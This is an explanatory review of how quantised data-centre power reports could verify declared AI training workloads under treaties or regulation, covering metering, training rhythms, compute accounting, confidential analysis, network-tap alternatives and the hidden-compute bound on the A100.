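# Quantised power reports for verifying AI training: what a coarse summary can confirm and what it reveals

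## What a facility power report contains and which claims it can check

Compute verification means checking, from outside, what the chips in an AI data centre have been doing. A government might want it in order to enforce a treaty that limits the training of large models, or a domestic rule that requires developers to register such training. The operator runs the data centre and states what computing it ran, which is called the declared workload. The verifier independently checks this claim. Electricity use is one source of evidence. Every operation on a chip uses energy, so readings from a meter on the supply cable contain some information about the computing. The verifier can own and seal the meter without having to trust any chip or program in the building.

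The power trace is the full series of readings from the facility's meter. The report is what the verifier receives from the site, which may be a long list of readings, a monthly total, or only a verdict of "consistent" or "not consistent". Operators generally prefer to release less. How much they can withhold while still supporting a claim depends on the claim and on how they reduce the trace to a report.

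Much of this work descends from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed using firmware on AI chips rather than power meters. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run so that inspectors could check that the run produced those snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain to prevent secret stockpiles. The plan requires trustworthy firmware, and many chips already sold lack the security features for it. Sensors outside the chip avoid that dependence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts them as one of six largely independent layers of verification and notes that inspectors could retrofit them to existing hardware.

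### From the chip to the site meter

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW for an hour uses 100 MWh, and so does a site that draws 200 MW for half an hour and nothing for the rest. An energy total therefore gives the average power over a period but doesn't show how power varied within it.

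*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how electricity is distributed at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 AI chips. Each chip draws up to roughly 1 kW. A rack holds 36 chips, along with ordinary processors, network cards and fans, and has a power budget of about 49 kW. Several racks share a power panel rated at 197.5 kW. A main switchboard of around 3 MW feeds smaller switchboards, which feed the panels. The planners set aside 300 kW of the main switchboard's capacity for cooling and other machinery. Each of the site's five buildings takes about 30 MW.

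Power can be metered at any level from the whole site to a single chip. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data centre, while precise readings for single chips could require redesigning servers to fit a sensor beside each of thousands of chips. Metering the whole site is cheaper and less intrusive, but the reading includes power used by cooling, storage and networking. The verifier must estimate and subtract these, and each estimate adds error.

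Meters also process what they measure. In Meta's racks, a metering chip in the power supply passes on a reading every tenth of a second, a second processor turns these into a running one-second average, and the logging system stores a value every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the results with an oscilloscope and with the sensors on the power panels, and found that the rack readings were consistently too high. This is probably because the averaging methods differed and because the power supplies' metering is designed to avoid under-reporting, which could lead to an overload. The engineers corrected for the bias by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, the value that 70% of them do not exceed. A verifier who checked an energy limit against the uncorrected readings would overestimate an honest operator's energy use.

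### Why training has a rhythm and serving users does not

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples and compute how the model's weights should change. They then exchange and combine their results, and no chip can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. During the exchange, the chips do little arithmetic and draw less power. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that because the whole job waits at the same point, the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together instead of averaging out. The rate at which the steps repeat is the iteration cadence.

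The usual figures for this rhythm come from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who modelled training loads to study grid stability. They put its frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), with computing taking up 55 to 80% of each cycle and power dropping by an average of 30% during communication. They assembled these values from published measurements and profiling studies, since data from the newest large sites are not public. The 30% figure is best read as a working assumption, and the drop can be much deeper. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for rack power supplies, gives 80% for Nvidia's H100 chip and describes a 50,000-chip job that might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW.

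The rhythm isn't perfectly steady either, because an overheating chip or a congested network link slows every other chip in the job for seconds or hours. It can also disappear when nobody is trying to hide the training. Large synchronised power swings endanger the grid and the site's own equipment, so Meta's engineers wrote software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations. Ardestani and colleagues found that the software completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and slowed training by less than 3%.

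*From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how chips behave during inference, when a model is serving users. They shift rapidly among three states: reading a prompt, which takes a lot of computing; generating the answer, which draws less power; and idling. Requests arrive when users send them, and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the machines don't all change state together. Adding up many machines widens the difference between training and inference. If 10,000 servers each fluctuate by 1 kW in step, the site fluctuates by 10 MW. If they fluctuate independently, the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of servers, to about 0.1 MW.

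Inference usually lacks the regular power cycle of training, but its load follows a slow daily pattern. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 1 MW inference site from measured server traces and real request patterns, and the site's load rose after nine in the morning and fell after ten at night. Inference servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of stored requests overnight, can still fall into a cycle much like that of training.

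### Sampling rate, averaging window and bin width

Three settings decide how much of the trace survives in the report.

The *sampling rate* is the number of readings the meter takes per second, in hertz. Slow sampling can miss rapid changes in power or make them look like slower ones. For example, a fluctuation that repeats at 0.9 Hz, read once a second, appears in the data as an oscillation with a period of ten seconds.

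The *averaging window* is the time over which the meter averages power to produce one reading. If the window is exactly as long as one training step, it covers one full computing phase and one full communication phase wherever it starts, so the readings don't show the alternation between them.

The *bin width* is the size of the ranges into which the operator sorts the readings. With 5 MW bins, a reading of 83.6 MW becomes "80–85". This rounding is called quantisation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the main simulation study of training detection at a site meter, varies the sampling rate and the window but does not round the readings.

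An invented example illustrates the settings. A site has a 100 MW grid connection and runs one large training job. Cooling, storage and networking draw a steady 18 MW. The AI chips draw 80 MW while computing and 56 MW (30% less) while communicating. Each training step lasts exactly one second, with 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 seconds of communication, so the site alternates between 98 MW and 74 MW and averages 90.8 MW while the job runs. Once during the hour, a chip fails and the job stops for six minutes, while the site draws 40 MW.

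| What the report holds | Figures per hour | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instantaneous readings a second | 36,000 | 98 and 74 MW by turns; 40 MW in the stoppage |
| Half-second averages | 7,200 | 98 and 83.6 MW by turns; 40 MW in the stoppage |
| One-second averages | 3,600 | 90.8 MW; 40 MW in the stoppage |
| One-minute averages in 5 MW bins | 60 | "90–95" 54 times, "40–45" six times |
| One-hour average in a 5 MW bin | 1 | "85–90" |

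Averaging over half a second shrinks the swing from 24 MW to 14.4 MW, and averaging over one second removes it. Meta's rack meters average over one second, so its ordinary logs would be a poor place to look for a training rhythm near 1 Hz. Rounding hides less in this example, since half-second averages in 5 MW bins would still alternate between "95–100" and "80–85". The stoppage remains visible over much longer windows than the rhythm does, and disappears only in the hourly average of 85.7 MW. The last row limits the hour's energy to between 85 and 90 MWh, so a busy inference site that averaged 87 MW would have filed the same report.

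### Three claims and the two ways to get them wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is flagging an operator that did only what it declared, and the false-alarm rate is how often a test does this. A missed violation is passing an operator that broke the rule. Each error takes a different form depending on the claim.

The first claim an operator might make is that *a declared training run of a stated size took place*. A power report can refute this claim but cannot confirm it. If the job in the example ran for 30 days at 90.8 MW, it used about 65,400 MWh, so a report of 20,000 MWh for the site would contradict the claim. A report of 65,000 MWh would be consistent with it, but the same chips could have used that much energy multiplying random numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that a meter cannot confirm that the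 declared work ran. The paper assumes that it did and leaves the proof to other methods, such as re-running parts of the training.

The check misses a violation here if it passes a fictitious run, declared to hide something else that drew similar power. It raises a false alarm if it flags a genuine run that used less energy than the verifier expected, which can easily happen. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering the power limit of Meta's chips from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce their performance by only 5%, so the same run would need about 12% less chip energy.

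A second claim is that *total computation stayed under a limit*. Rules of this type exist because the amount of computing in a training run is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To test the claim, the verifier works out the most energy that the declared work could have needed. Only a total above that figure is suspicious, because hidden computing can only add to the energy used. The test needs only a single total for the whole period.

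An operator who wants to evade this check does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for undeclared work. The check can also raise false alarms about honest but inefficient operators, who may be unable to account for all the computing that their electricity could have powered. Baker and colleagues observe that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical capacity in actual use, can range from below 1% to around 90%. Training programs also often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips execute more operations than the model requires. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help inefficient operators improve, possibly with compensation, since the help amounts to a transfer of technology.

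The third claim is that *a site declared for inference did no training*. Energy totals are of little use here, as the hourly figure in the example shows, so the evidence has to come from the rhythm of the power draw. The check can miss training if the operator disguises or smooths away its rhythm. It can raise a false alarm if other work has a regular rhythm, as the overnight batches do. Hardware can also produce a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured a slow oscillation, at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, from the power controller of a single chip.

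Since a verifier would watch a site continuously, small error rates add up. A day has 288 five-minute stretches of data, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each stretch would flag an honest site about three times a day. A workable scheme has to combine evidence from many stretches before anyone acts on it.

The two errors also differ in how easily they are noticed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor for a single chip that learns from recordings of permitted work and flags whatever looks different. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the problem is obvious. The monitor could fail silently when training contaminated the recordings, missing hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. One safeguard is to feed the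 monitor known training from time to time and check that it raises an alarm, though this does not expose every kind of contamination.

A false alarm is a nuisance to the verifier, but it could be worse for an honest operator, who may have to clear its name by disclosing the details that a coarse report was meant to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding can respond with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive measurement, and eventually a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. No meter setting can reveal violations at a data centre that the verifier does not know about, so finding hidden sites is a separate task.

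### What operators want to keep private

Some of the secrets are technical, such as model weights, training data and hyperparameters, which Shavit's plan already required to stay confidential. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the batch size, which is the number of examples the chips process per step. A competitor who learned a model's size and how its developer trains it would avoid expensive experiments. According to Ko and Zhu, the cadence depends on the model's architecture and the batch size. The ripple that would expose undeclared training may therefore also give hints about the design of declared training.

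Power data can also reveal commercial secrets. The start, stoppages and end of a large training run may hint at when a new model will be released. Utilisation affects how much the operator pays for each unit of useful computing. At an inference site, the daily power curve follows customers' activity, which a cloud company may have to keep confidential. Vercellino and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, which they treat as business-sensitive.

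The stakes are higher between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal something of strategic value. The brief lists tamper-detecting power meters as a possible tool, and notes that they cannot confirm the internal details of a computation. That limitation is part of their appeal to operators, but companies still treat some power data as sensitive. Ardestani and colleagues published a power budget for Meta's racks detailed enough to list 15 watts for each solid-state drive, yet withheld the figures for the network cards as confidential.

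## Four views on how much power data a verifier should receive

Researchers disagree about how much of a site's power trace the verifier needs. A monthly energy total may be enough if other checks identify the work that used the energy. Another proposal is to record power in detail, analyse the readings in a secure facility and release only the result. Some researchers want readings fast enough to follow individual training steps. Sceptics doubt that power data in any form would help much, and some would record network traffic instead.

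People often hold more than one of these views. Mauricio Baker led the 2025 report that describes both the accounting behind an energy total and the confidential analysis of detailed readings. Baker also co-wrote the two 2026 studies by Kimpson and colleagues, one arguing for fast readings and the other testing how much hidden computing an energy total can exclude.

### An energy total as one entry in an account

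Baker and colleagues start from declarations. The operator reports its large computing jobs, and the verifier then has to establish that the reports are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no hidden data centres exist. Power meters help to show whether known data centres did anything else. The method is compute accounting, which means tracing nearly all the computing at a site to jobs that the verifier has checked:

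1. The operator declares its jobs and keeps the code, the data and the checkpoints, or snapshots of the model's weights.
2. The verifier picks neighbouring checkpoints at random, re-runs the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the result is approximately the same. For inference, the verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts.
3. The verifier works out how many operations the declared jobs required, either from the design of the model and the amount of data or by measuring the re-run.
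4. Using meters at the site, the verifier estimates how much computing the chips did in total.
5. The verifier subtracts the declared computing from the total. The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run.

The case for sending only a total is that the meter is used only in step 4. Re-running the declared jobs shows what they were, so the power data just has to show how much computing took place. The operator can keep the detailed trace, including its stoppages and daily patterns, private.

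Baker and colleagues describe three ways of matching the measured computing to the declared jobs, and each needs different data from the meters. They don't argue for a single energy figure as such.

| What the verifier measures | How much of it the declared jobs explain |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours: the number of chips in use multiplied by the hours they run | Declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × its assumed utilisation) |
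| Operations performed, estimated from power | Declared operations × the permitted ratio of performed to necessary operations |
| Chip-hours and physical signatures, such as the pattern of power draw over time | Chip-hours whose signature matches that of a checked job |

Counting chip-hours doesn't require precise readings. The verifier needs to know which machines were running and for how long, so readings that only separate busy machines from idle ones might be enough. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that distributes power to each server, although a large site would need many meters.

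It is harder to decide how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. An honest operator achieves 40% of that peak and declares a training run of 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the verifier assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as a common level for training, the declared run accounts for only 8 million chip-hours. The other 2 million could have supplied 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> hidden operations, a quarter of the size of the declared run, and the verifier can't tell whether the operator was inefficient or dishonest. Assuming a lower utilisation would clear the honest operator, but a more efficient operator could then finish its declared run early and secretly use the spare hours. Baker and colleagues would reduce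 this uncertainty by estimating the utilisation that similar jobs have achieved on similar hardware.

An energy total is most directly useful for the second method, which estimates operations from power. The verifier multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per joule, and adds up the results. If efficiency stays constant for the whole period, this sum equals the total energy multiplied by the operations per joule. But efficiency varies with the number format, clock speed, temperature and amount of data moving to and from memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might only be able to list the possibilities for each chip, with one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the listed jobs.

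Training often repeats calculations, which adds to the uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a declared run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the verifier allows for the extra operations, an operator that avoids recomputation can use them for something else. Baker and colleagues propose a cap on the ratio of performed to necessary operations. Forbidding recomputation would remove the need for an allowance but make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

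An operator can also cheat by overstating the work it declares. It might declare the same job twice, submit code padded with calculations it never ran, or declare inference whose answers it could predict without running the full model. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates, checking the code, and requiring the operator to reproduce intermediate results. They consider padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

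Re-running also has weaknesses. An operator could join records from different training runs, or write training code that loads weights prepared in advance. Randomly chosen starting weights and a random order for the training data make such forgeries much harder, but researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent. A random data order also can't be used when the model generates its own training data as it goes. The accounting helps because an operator with little unexplained computing has little available for forging records. The two checks depend on each other, so a serious failure in one weakens both.

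Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to work best where an agreement can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. This is more likely in the agreement's early years, because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. It is uncertain how small that fraction can be. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the hidden-compute bound (β), the most undeclared computation that an energy reading can't rule out, and concluded that power measurements alone constrain computing only weakly.

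### Detailed readings, analysed in confidence

Supporters of confidential analysis would collect detailed readings and restrict what leaves the analysis, because averaging and rounding destroy evidence before anyone has examined it. If a monthly total looks suspicious, the verifier can't recover the hourly pattern that might have explained it. On this view, the operator's secrets are safe as long as nobody outside can obtain the readings.

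Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and runs the machines so that the operator can't rig the analysis. The operator controls the room and everything that leaves it. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the people at the screens and check that nobody carries out a storage device. The parties could handle the meters similarly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already read monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision, and a data centre's owner could open a random sample of meters to look for unauthorised functions.

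A yes-or-no verdict is a single bit, whereas the weights of a large model can run to terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. They would start with the verdict and release more only if the finding was ambiguous. For instance, an operator whose power use looked odd one month might agree to disclose one more figure, even if it would never have agreed to hand over the trace.

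Whether the tests should be secret is harder to settle. If the operator can read the verifier's test in advance, it can look for ways to pass while breaking the rules. If it can't, it has to worry that the test extracts information about something other than compliance. Limiting the test's output to one bit reduces the second risk, and software can restrict what the test does with the data.

Confidential analysis requires equipment that both sides trust. In nuclear arms control, a device that analyses sensitive measurements and releases only an agreed result has long been called an information barrier. Supporters of confidential analysis have to show that such a device can work for a data centre, where the operator may be a state with a strong incentive to interfere with it.

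### Readings fast enough to follow each training step

Re-running a workload can show what kind of work used the energy, which an energy total can't. But this requires the operator to hand over code, data and checkpoints to a facility that both sides trust. In their detection study, Kimpson and colleagues want a test that needs none of these. In it, the verifier clamps a meter to the input cable and looks for the iteration cadence, the roughly once-a-second rhythm of synchronous training.

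The test uses the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. Training, unlike inference, produces a narrow peak at the iteration cadence. Because the cadence drifts, the verifier's software tracks the peak. In the simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was fast enough to detect training that the operator didn't try to hide.

Kimpson and colleagues accept that an operator can disguise the rhythm, but they argue that changing a training run's schedule to do so makes the run slower or makes the model learn less from the same computing. A test that an operator can evade only by making training much less efficient could still be a useful deterrent.

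Two studies used more intrusive sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe that took 10 million readings a second around a chip's power supply cables, and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used once-a-second data from the chips' own counters, including memory use as well as power. Their accuracy was 98.2%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% when the hardest workloads were disguised. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that an agreement would often give the verifier such close access. They expect meters on racks or on the supply to a whole building, taking around ten readings a second.

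A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 a day, compared with 24 hourly figures, but the readings don't all have to leave the site. The detection software turns each five-minute stretch into one score and compares it with a threshold. A trusted computer at the data centre could run this software and report only the outcome. The case for fast readings is therefore compatible with confidential analysis, but it conflicts with any scheme that first averages the trace over a minute or an hour.

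Baker and colleagues had already listed physical-signature matching as an option for compute accounting. They suggested that an operator might be able to run a declared job in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, which would free the remaining hours for other work.

### Doubts that power data can carry verification

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya considers rules that rival states might want to agree on. These might require AI models to reason in text that people can monitor, require developers to report each model during and after training and have it approved before anyone uses it, and ban even approved models from uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya argues that aggregate properties, such as the total computation in a training run or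 the split between training and inference, show little about compliance with these rules. An approved model would presumably draw about the same power whether it was writing honest emails or fraudulent ones.

How strong this objection is depends on what the agreement restricts. If it only limits the size of training runs, total computing is what the verifier wants to know. Cankaya instead plans for the violation that is hardest to detect, the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose, reasoning that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and secret training.

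Scher and Thiergart do consider a limit on large training runs, but they doubt that power data can enforce even that against a state. An operator might make training look like inference by running it 20% slower, a delay that a government could easily accept. The 20% is an example rather than a measurement, and simulations by Kimpson and colleagues found a much larger penalty for evading their detector. But those simulations covered a particular set of disguises, and a state could spend years looking for others.

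Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power draw could become feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the operator's code. An inspector would read the code to confirm that the chips were running, say, inference on a particular model, and record their power draw at the same time. This would give the verifier a correctly labelled baseline from the same machines and software it would later monitor. Afterwards, the inspector would need only the power readings, and would return to the code if the readings departed from the baseline or the operator changed its usual work.

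The baseline matters because a classifier trained elsewhere may fail on unfamiliar chips, software and models, and an operator can choose unfamiliar ones on purpose. With a baseline, the operator has to keep its permitted work recognisable. Scher and Thiergart rate the approach highly feasible within two years, but acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code running. Code is also among the operator's most sensitive possessions. Access to it might be easier to accept if the inspector were neutral, lived on site and had limited contact with home.

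Scher and Thiergart also support compute accounting, with power as one of several sources of evidence. Their doubts are about power readings taken without any access to the workload that produced them.

### Limiting or recording network traffic

Scher and Thiergart find limiting the network an especially promising alternative. The chips in a large training run exchange a lot of data at every step, whereas text inference can run on a much smaller group of chips that sends out little more than the answers. An agreement could therefore require data centres to group their chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and leave security cameras behind without seeing any code.

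Limiting the speed of a pod's connection avoids the problem of unexplained computing, because a pod with a slow enough connection can't efficiently take part in a larger training run, however much work it does. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology could provide such limits within a year. However, the limits might obstruct permitted services that handle images or video, and they would lose their value if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

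Cankaya would record network traffic instead. In this design, network taps copy the data passing through the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside world. Each tap converts the data into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if anyone alters it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and can't later substitute another version without producing a different hash.

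The verifier then picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility inside the data centre, where computers check it against the hash, rerun the declared computation and test whether the work was allowed. If the checks find no problem, the verifier learns only which hashes passed.

Like Baker and colleagues, Cankaya relies on confidential analysis with a minimal output. The main difference is the hardware. Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rival states to build a complex chip that both can trust, and proposes at least three separate computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves unless their outputs match.

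Random sampling keeps the amount of re-running manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided that every check on a false record exposes it. With 1% of the records false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection. With 0.1% false, the verifier needs about 3,000. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records the site produces. But sampling limits only the fraction of false records, so a larger site could hide more work within the same 1%.

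Cankaya's design makes almost no use of power as evidence of computing. It includes a form of resource accounting, which compares a site's output with the capacity of its hardware, but the evidence would come from network taps, memory tests and re-running. Power cables matter mainly because an operator might use them to smuggle data past the taps, so the paper recommends filtering them.

A tap can only record traffic that passes through it, so the approach depends on closing other routes. Cankaya thinks holding hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* centres on a related limit. All traffic would pass through a verifier-controlled device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The operator would then have to show that a permitted computation, given the recorded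 inputs, predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for smuggled information.

If the limit were 1,000 bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of the site would take about 250 years. The limit would be a much weaker barrier to secret inference, because answers may be short and the channel could still carry around twenty words of plain English a second.

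These proposals can address more kinds of rule than a power meter, but they require isolated machines, extensive record-keeping and physical security throughout the site. Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and lists many unsolved engineering problems, including how to install the taps securely. A power meter is far simpler to install, so it is worth finding out how much it can contribute before dismissing it.

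### The price of greater assurance

An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military and foreign affairs, uses a nuclear negotiation as a warning for AI. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The ban would have required inspections because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

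The article applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check how much computing a run used, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their utilisation and network traffic. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and which facilities support national security work. Giving the monitor more assurance may therefore expose something valuable, while limiting that exposure leaves more uncertainty. Better AI analysis makes the problem worse, because the same tools that detect a prohibited run can extract secrets from the compliance data.

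The article points out that even a coarse report may be unsafe, because a series of aggregate statements about computing could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An observer could combine such reports with power data, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, in which case rounding a monthly total may hide very little.

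Old data can also become more revealing as analysis software improves. Cankaya wants operators to keep their records so that future software can find violations that today's software would miss. The War on the Rocks article considers the danger that a rival will use future software to find secrets in data it already holds. Cankaya's design reduces this danger by giving the verifier only hashes, whereas a verifier that received a full power trace could reanalyse it indefinitely.

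The article leaves room for monitoring but calls for "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Supporters of confidential analysis hope to achieve something similar, but the article treats it as conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

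### Four questions of fact

Governments will still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, as they did in 1963. But much of the disagreement about power data is over questions that calculation and experiment can help answer.

How much power data a verifier needs depends on how much hidden computing an energy total can rule out. If the energy not explained by declared work is less than any prohibited training run would use, compute accounting can work with very little power data. If it could be as much as the declared work uses, the verifier needs other measurements, however accurate the meter is.

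An operator that reports energy in steps of 1,000 MWh could use extra energy, up to nearly 1,000 MWh, without changing the reported figure. This matters a great deal if the verifier can otherwise predict the site's energy use closely, but much less if that prediction is already uncertain by several thousand MWh.

A single figure for the whole period may be enough to check the total amount of computing, but the rhythm test needs readings taken at short intervals, which an operator may be unwilling to release.

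*Can both sides trust a verdict?* The verifier has to know that the device ran the agreed test on genuine readings, and the operator has to know that the verdict carries no hidden information. If a device can meet both conditions, the parties can collect detailed readings without sending them off site. Otherwise, they have to decide how much of the power trace the operator will hand over.

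## How closely an energy total limits the amount of computation

An energy total limits only loosely how much computing a site can have done, because the energy per operation varies widely and the operator controls most of the causes of that variation. Kimpson and colleagues derived a formula for the hidden-compute bound (β) and measured its inputs on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. In the worst case, the energy reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. With further checks and assumptions, the figure fell to 0.059.

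### Why one total fits many amounts of work

The derivation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

Here *P* is the power in watts, or joules per second, and *F* is the number of operations per second. The energy per operation, *r*, is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The overhead, *P*<sub>0</sub>, is the power that doesn't depend on *F*, such as the power lost to current leaking through an idle chip.

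The energy used over a period equals the average energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. The verifier knows only the total. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ. A more precise meter wouldn't help, since the reading is the same in both cases. Measuring for longer wouldn't help either, because the gap between the two possible operation counts grows along with the total energy.

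The energy per operation depends on four things:

- *Number format.* A chip can store a number in 32 bits (the format fp32), in 16 (fp16) or as an 8-bit integer (int8). Shorter numbers need smaller circuits.
- *Operand values.* Operands are the numbers that the chip multiplies. Transistors use energy when they switch, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.
- *Data location.* Fetching a number from distant memory takes more energy than reusing one already on the chip.
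- *Voltage.* The energy rises with the square of the voltage, and a chip needs more voltage to run at a higher clock speed.

Clock speed affects *r* only through the voltage. At a fixed voltage, doubling the speed doubles both the operations per second and the power they use, so each operation uses the same energy.

Engineers can predict a chip's energy use accurately if they know what the chip did. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicted the energy used by matrix multiplications on Nvidia's newer B200 chip with a mean error of 0.69%, using counts of operations and data transfers from the chip's own counters. But a verifier has to infer the operations from the energy, and many different counts produce the same energy. A verifier who distrusts the operator also can't rely on the chip's counters.

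In this model, a detailed power trace contains no more information about the number of operations than the energy total does, because the operator can vary *r* and *P*<sub>0</sub> from moment to moment. Real chips can change their power only at a limited rate, and their clocks adjust in particular ways. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these constraints could learn more from the trace, but they left this for future work. Their results give an operator some reason to send only a total when the claim is about the amount of computing.

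### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose the operator does all the work it declared and some hidden work as well. The energy total raises an alarm only if it exceeds the most that the declared work could have needed, so the room for hidden work is greatest when the declared work used as little energy as possible.

The derivation uses the following quantities. The values are for declared work in fp16 and hidden work in int8.

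| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Declared work as a share of the chip's capacity | Chosen by the operator |
| *F*<sub>max</sub> | Most operations per second in the declared format | 312 trillion |
| *r*<sub>high</sub> | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| *r*<sub>low</sub> | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| *r*<sub>hidden</sub> | Lowest extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
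| Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> | Highest possible overhead minus the lowest | 41.2 W |
| *γ* | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by peak speed in the declared one | 2 |

Each second, the declared work consists of *h* × *F*<sub>max</sub> operations. The verifier has to allow *r*<sub>high</sub> for each, though they may have cost only *r*<sub>low</sub>, and it has to allow for the highest overhead when the true overhead may have been the lowest. The operator can spend the difference on hidden work without causing an alarm:

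spare power = (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *h* × *F*<sub>max</sub> + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub>

Dividing by *r*<sub>hidden</sub> gives the number of hidden operations per second that this power could support. Dividing again by *F*<sub>max</sub> turns the number into a share of the chip's capacity:

energy limit = [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *h* + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *F*<sub>max</sub>] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

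The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the time, which leaves 1 − *h*. In that time the chip can work at *γ* times the declared format's peak speed:

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits.

The A100's worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. These operations would need 287 watts at 2.19 pJ each but only 144 watts at 1.10 pJ, a difference of 143 watts. The uncertainty about overhead adds 41 watts, for a total of 184 watts, which is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. The declared work leaves 58% of the chip's time free, which is also enough for about 361 trillion operations a second at the int8 peak of 624 trillion. Dividing 361 trillion by the fp16 peak of 312 trillion gives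 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because β measures capacity in fp16 operations, and the chip performs int8 operations twice as fast.

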